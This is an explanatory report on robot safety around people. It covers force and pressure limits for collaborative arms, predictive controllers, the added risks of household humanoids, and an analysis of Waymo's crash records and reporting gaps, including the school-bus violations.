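Robots that hand parts to people or work at the same bench cannot keep a metre away. Power and force limiting lets them come closer by capping how hard they may press or hit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists limits that TS 15066 also uses, some of which are in the table. Clamping means the robot traps part of the body against something, while in a free impact the person can recoil.

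| Part of the body | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, free impact | Pressure limit, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No extra allowance | 110 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No extra allowance | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² |

A robot has to stay within limits on both force and pressure. If it presses on the back of a hand with 140 newtons through an edge of half a square centimetre, the force is just acceptable, but the pressure is 280 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit of about 190 to 200 there. Rounding the edge to touch a full square centimetre halves the pressure to 140, which is within the limit.

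The pressure limits come from tests on 100 volunteers, who reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. The doubling for free impacts was an estimate that DGUV called conservative. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later experiments with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation that measured impact limits directly to check such estimates.

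A rough calculation converts these force limits into speeds. It models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the value that DGUV gives for test equipment, and the moving part of the robot as a mass of 10 kilograms. If the person doesn't recoil, the peak force is v·√(km), where v is the speed at impact, k the stiffness and m the mass. A force of 280 newtons then corresponds to 0.56 metres a second. For the face, with a limit of 65 newtons and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the speed is 0.075 metres a second. Padding or recoil would allow higher speeds in both cases, but a robot that might hit someone's face still has to move very slowly.

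DGUV tells designers to keep the head out of the robot's reach, for example by limiting how high the arm can go. They must also provide a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. Large, heavy or angular workpieces are generally unsuitable for robots working close to people.

Like the distance formula, these limits don't require knowing what a worker will do, but they have a similar drawback. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that integrators typically set one constant speed, low enough to be safe in the worst collision possible at that workplace. A robot may have to move slowly all day because a worker might bend down once and put their head near the gripper.

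### Arms that predict their co-workers

A robot arm could lose less time if it responded to what people are doing. Bajrami and colleagues cite earlier work on zones that shrink and grow as the robot moves, which cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed application of TS 15066. That method assumes the robot already has the person's exact position.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the fixed walking speed with a forecast of the person's movement. Their program tracks the person's position, speed and acceleration. It assumes the acceleration will stay the same while the arm reacts and brakes, and calculates how close the person and the arm would come. The arm has to keep this distance above 25 centimetres.

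The researchers compared three controllers in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds each, or just over four hours. The arm moved objects back and forth while a recording of a person played nearby.

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard separation monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Forecast, arm slows down and may leave its path slightly | 789 | 92.91% |
| Forecast, arm may dodge freely | 994 | 62.91% |

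With the researchers' settings, the standard formula lets the arm approach someone 1 metre away at up to 0.56 metres a second. At half a metre, the arm has to nearly stop, even if the person is standing still. The standard controller took about six minutes a lap, compared with 19 seconds for the one that slowed down and left its path only slightly. The arm that dodged freely was fastest, but it often missed its targets and swung into the space where the person was working.

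The gain depends on people not changing their movements suddenly. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre a second towards a person's still hand, 60 centimetres away. With the same settings, the arm needs 35 centimetres to react and stop, so it is forecast to stop 25 centimetres from the hand and is just within its limit. If the hand then shoots out towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, the two meet in about a quarter of a second, while the arm is still moving. The standard formula would have limited the arm to 0.13 metres a second at that distance.

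Parma and colleagues also tested a physical arm. At times, the forecast distance fell below the limit while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse instantly. They suggest enlarging the 25-centimetre buffer, which would reduce the time saved. The recorded person in the simulations could not react to the arm, so the results don't show how workers would respond to one that keeps moving when they come near.

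A robot arm can also take into account how the worker will react to its movements. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied two simulated arms that had to move separate objects across a shared table. A robot controlled one arm, and a person or simulated person controlled the other. The robot generated possible movements for both arms, including waiting, and looked for Nash equilibria among them. There were often several, such as one for each arm going first.

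To choose between equilibria, the robot combined a convention with what it had seen. The convention favoured whichever arm had the shorter clear path to its goal. If the other arm kept pushing ahead, the robot gave more weight to equilibria in which it waited itself. With simulated people who were defensive, selfish or followed the convention, it had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner. With real people, it performed much like two people working together. But nobody risked injury in this simulation, and the planner assumed that people would do anything to avoid a collision. A factory could use such a method to reduce stoppages, with a separate safety function to protect workers who have not noticed the arm.

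Adding a safety function also complicates prediction, because people respond to what the robot does after the safety function has changed its plan. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a mobile robot that carries a load behind a person. For each movement it considers, the robot first works out what its safety limits would allow, then predicts whether the person would walk on, slow down or wait. In the paper's tests, it had the highest success rate when the person could walk through a gap but the robot had to go round.

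### Why a home is harder

ISO 10218 does not cover homes, because it excludes consumer products and any place where the public or "non-working adults" have access. It also leaves out the hazards of moving around when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so it would not fully cover a household robot even in a factory.

The distance formula would make many home robots stop whenever people were nearby. A kitchen may have little more than a metre between its counters, so a robot that needs 1.09 metres of clearance would stop whenever someone came in. The formula also works only if sensors detect everyone in time. An integrator can place a scanner to cover the approaches to a fixed arm, but a home robot moves between rooms where a door, a sofa or an open cupboard may hide a person.

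Force limits are hard to apply in homes because people of different sizes share the space. A factory designer can protect heads by keeping the robot's arm low. In a home, a four-year-old's face may be level with the worktop where an adult's hands are, and a child may also be lying on the floor. If a robot must allow for contact with a face at any of these heights, it would have to move at a few centimetres a second unless it is very light or well padded. The DGUV table has no separate limits for children and none for pets.

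Predicting what people will do is also less reliable at home. A noisily rational model may fit an adult making dinner, but a toddler may run at the robot out of curiosity. Ghose and colleagues had their cooking robot take turns with the person, which makes it easier to infer the recipe and keeps the two from moving at once. A family can't be expected to take turns with a machine all day, and a child who doesn't know the rule may reach in during the robot's turn.

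### Avoid the collision or make it harmless

Some household tasks require contact with a person. A robot that helps someone put on a jacket has to pull a sleeve along their arm, and if it stopped whenever the arm came close, it could never finish. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines safety as either avoiding a collision or making its impact harmless. The paper's planner looks for movements that meet this definition with high probability, given the uncertainty about how the person will move.

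The second option matters most when the robot cannot rule out a collision. A planner that must avoid all contact finds no safe plan near an arm that could move in any direction, just as the car beside a crowded pavement had no safe speed. If gentle contact is acceptable, the robot can continue slowly. Suppose a gripper acts like a mass of 5 kilograms and might hit a person's upper arm. DGUV limits the force on the upper arm to 150 newtons for clamping and 300 newtons for a free impact, and gives the arm a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre. By the earlier calculation, the gripper and arm may meet at up to 0.77 metres a second in a free impact. If the person could jerk their arm towards the gripper at 0.5 metres a second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.27 metres a second.

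Li and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on a physical robot that helped with dressing. The planner found more efficient plans than collision avoidance alone would have allowed. The approach suits light, slow robots, but a car weighing more than a tonne would have to move very slowly for its impacts to be harmless.

The guarantee still relies on the model of the person. Far from the person's arm, the robot may move faster than the harmless speed because it predicts no collision. If that prediction is wrong, the impact may be harmful. A robot that always stayed below the harmless speed would not need the prediction, but it would take longer to dress someone. A limit on impacts also does not cover a sleeve that catches on a thumb and twists the wrist. Limits for working adults do not account for the fragile skin or stiff shoulders that people who need help with dressing may have.

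### Robots that fall over when they stop

Factory arms have brakes that hold them in place when the power goes off, so cutting the power is a dependable last resort. But a two-legged humanoid needs power to balance, so if it loses power while standing, it may fall whether its joints go slack or lock.

A falling humanoid can hit a person much harder than the contact limits allow. If it weighs 30 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 250 joules. In the spring model of the chest, an impact at the 280-newton limit involves about 1.6 joules. A person underneath would absorb only part of the fall's energy, but even a small share would exceed the limit. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, it can hit anyone within 1.7 metres, and its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second.

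A humanoid can usually stop walking and keep balancing, which is enough if someone comes too close, but not if the fault is in the balancing system or the battery. The robot could kneel or sit before its power goes off, but this has to work even when something else has failed. And if kneeling took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second could cover 3.2 metres before the robot was down, more than the length of many kitchens. A robot with wheels on a wide base avoids the problem but can't climb stairs.

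No existing standard fully covered these machines in factories. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, explained that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, which national standards bodies can comment on. It covers robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they balance on legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and a second part on installing the robots is still to come.

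For homes, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, such as a machine that fetches things around the house, but ISO wrote it before anyone sold humanoids to families. A new EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the current directive in January 2027. It requires designers to consider both dangerous contact and the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine. It also requires outside assessment of certain safety components that change their behaviour through machine learning.

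Makers of home humanoids mostly emphasise soft, light bodies. 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, with first deliveries planned for 2026, and said the robot weighed about 30 kilograms and had a soft polymer body and tendon-driven joints. The same month, Figure introduced a humanoid covered in textiles, with foam where its joints might pinch someone, but was not yet selling it to households. These features should reduce the pressure and force of ordinary contact. They help much less if the robot falls on someone, because a few centimetres of foam cannot gently absorb most of 250 joules. Unitree, which sells small humanoids to individuals, has instead warned users to keep a safe distance from its robots. That advice resembles the factory rule, but it relies on the person to keep the distance, which a small child cannot do.

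## What does the record of driverless cars show about interaction?

Driverless taxis have a far longer record among the public than home robots do. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had had 841 fewer injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo publishes the underlying crash rates per million miles.

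| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

### How solid are the totals?

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark, because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

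The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

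Waymo researchers published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The researchers found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have over the same distance (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

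The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the operators' crash reports and counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If chance variation in the 64 crashes is the only source of error, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%.

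In San Francisco, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, but the two figures cover different crashes and periods. Streetsblog USA (2026), which considers human drivers far too low a standard, suggested that the 35% figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo did not use freeways during the study, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

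Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of similar severity and found that someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car, but in 28% of driverless crashes overall. If we raise Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, it is still about 72% below the benchmark. Airbag deployments provide another check because, according to Waymo, its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

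### Other operators

No comparable rates exist for most other companies. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators to report crashes since 2021, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require them to report mileage or fleet size. Of the crashes that the IIHS judged reportable, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These counts include crashes of cars with a human supervisor. Without mileage, they cannot show which company's cars are safest.

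Even picking out the driverless crashes is difficult, because Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but here it added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

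### Who runs into whom?

Waymo's figures by type of crash are more informative about interaction than the totals. The table shows crashes with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
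| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Drivers at intersections must work out who will go first, so the 96% reduction in crashes there is strong evidence that the cars handle this well. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected at the human rate.

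In most crashes involving driverless cars, someone else runs into the driverless car. Jang found that, in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one vehicle in each position. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), the most common scenario, at 33%, was a rear-end crash in which the vehicle in front had stopped.

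The eight-to-one ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit anyone, or that they brake in ways that cause others to hit them. Teoh and colleagues' rates support the first explanation. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If the cars' braking regularly surprised people, we would expect them to be rear-ended more often than human drivers. The 40% figure is uncertain, though, because it is based on only some of the 64 crashes.

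Jang also argues that the reports show no sign of abrupt braking, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary less often than human-driven vehicles (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

In other crashes, driverless cars were stationary much more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven vehicles. The driverless cars may have stopped in time to avoid a collision, which the other driver then caused anyway, or they may have stopped where others had to squeeze past. The reports do not include enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

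### What a crash report leaves out

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash requires a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. This excludes near misses, as well as sudden braking that injures a test driver without any impact.

The order covers crashes between other road users if the automated car contributed or allegedly contributed. Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane and the driver behind swerves and hits a cyclist. The operator has to report the crash if it learns of an allegation that its car contributed. If the car drives on and nobody mentions the car, there may be no report. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police data on human drivers exclude such crashes. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits harm that either kind of driver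 causes without contact.

Since June 2025, operators have not had to report a crash with damage under $1,000 unless no other vehicle was involved, their car hit something, or the crash met one of the criteria for serious cases, such as a hospital visit. The data therefore no longer include many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Anyone comparing reports from before and after the change could wrongly conclude that other drivers had become more careful around the cars.

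The operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes and may ask NHTSA to keep those descriptions confidential. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The structured data on points of contact showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched in only seven of them. Jang attributes the difference to the operators' wording and used the structured data for the main result.

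### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar cases, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

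Waymo assured the Austin district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place to fix the problem. The district replied that five of its cases had happened after that letter, School Bus Fleet reported. Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November and announced a recall in December, covering about 3,000 vehicles. It declined the district's request to suspend service, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and by late January the district had documented 23 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry, according to Education Week (2026).

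In one of the new cases, on 12 January, a Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus in all, including one driven by a human behind the Waymo car. That driver may have copied the Waymo car or may have been about to pass anyway.

Nobody crashed, so the case does not affect Waymo's crash rate. The case also shows why a count of violations is hard to interpret, since human drivers made the same mistake at the same bus. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus. The district's buses already carry cameras that record violations, and these could help count those encounters.

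### Blocked crews, hard braking and close calls

A driverless car can also do harm by obstructing people who are helping someone else. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Driverless cars also delayed emergency crews during the 2025 power cut. If a blocked ambulance reaches a patient too late, the harm appears in medical records and not in crash statistics.

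Sudden braking has hurt people outside the cars. NHTSA began investigating Zoox in May 2024 after its test vehicles braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to update their software. If the riders had swerved in time, the same braking would not have been reported as a crash.

Close calls can also show a car performing well. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes two clips that Waymo released. In one, a car stops for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked vehicle, and in the other, a car avoids a cyclist crossing against a red light. The clips show what the cars can do, but a company that chooses which clips to release has little reason to include failures.

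On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 7.6 metres a second to under 2.7 before the impact, and estimated that an attentive human would have hit her at about 6.3. That comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed because children were arriving at school, so the fast braking does not show whether the car had been going too fast for the street.

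### What happened when the cars became more assertive?

Waymo told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because it considered this necessary to expand its service in busy San Francisco. The change makes sense if drivers and pedestrians take advantage of a car that always gives way, but assertive driving relies more on others to react in time. That September, police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver.

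The school-bus violations became known the same autumn. Nobody has shown that the more assertive driving caused either problem, and a car can break a rule just because it misread the situation.

Crash rates show no large increase. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark up to January 2025, and the same figure up to June 2026. Almost four-fifths of the miles in the later figure were driven after the earlier study ended, so a sharp rise in these crashes should have been visible. A smaller rise might not have been, especially as Waymo expanded in several cities and changed its software during that time.

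Waymo combines results from different software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. At Waymo's current rate, a release that drives 20 million miles would have, on average, about 0.2 serious-injury crashes. Even a release five times as dangerous would have only about one. Serious crashes are therefore too rare to show quickly whether a change in driving style has made the cars less safe.

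### Two readings of the record

The crash totals can be read as evidence that the cars already interact well enough. The totals include every relevant crash involving contact with a moving or stopped car in traffic, regardless of fault, so a car that provoked others into hitting it would have a worse record. The largest reductions include crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, where road users have to anticipate one another.

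The airbag figures also count against the idea that the cars protect themselves at the expense of other vehicles. Subtracting the last row of the first table from the row above gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in other vehicles, which is about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is about 56% lower, a substantial reduction, though smaller than the 95% for airbags in the Waymo car itself.

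The other reading is that the totals hide harm that is rare or falls on people the car never touches. The totals do not include a child who has to step back from a car passing a school bus, or a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance. The school-bus cases also show that a fault in one kind of situation can persist after a recall while the totals stay good.

The evidence favours the first reading for ordinary collisions on the city streets where Waymo operates. It doesn't settle the second, because crash rates don't measure most of the harm in question. IIHS president David Harkey similarly called the cars safer "on a limited scale" but said the data system was inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

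Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Regulators could require every operator to report its driverless mileage by place and software release. They could also require records of long stops, blocked emergency vehicles and traffic violations, along with how often the cars faced each situation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending the current reporting order for three years, but an extension alone would not require operators to report mileage.

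Studying near misses requires more detailed records. Driverless cars' sensors can measure how hard the driver behind has to brake, or how close a cyclist comes, in every encounter. Independent researchers could compare these measurements with recordings from human-driven cars in the same places. If people had to brake hard more often behind driverless cars than behind human-driven ones, that would support the second reading, even if few of them crashed.

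Researchers would have to count all crashes in an area to find those that driverless cars cause between other road users. Suppose driverless cars replace 5% of a district's human driving and are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. The number of vehicles in injury crashes should fall by about 4%. A smaller fall could mean that the driverless cars were causing crashes between others. New speed limits or changes in traffic could easily hide a difference of this size, so researchers would need to compare many districts where the service began at different times.
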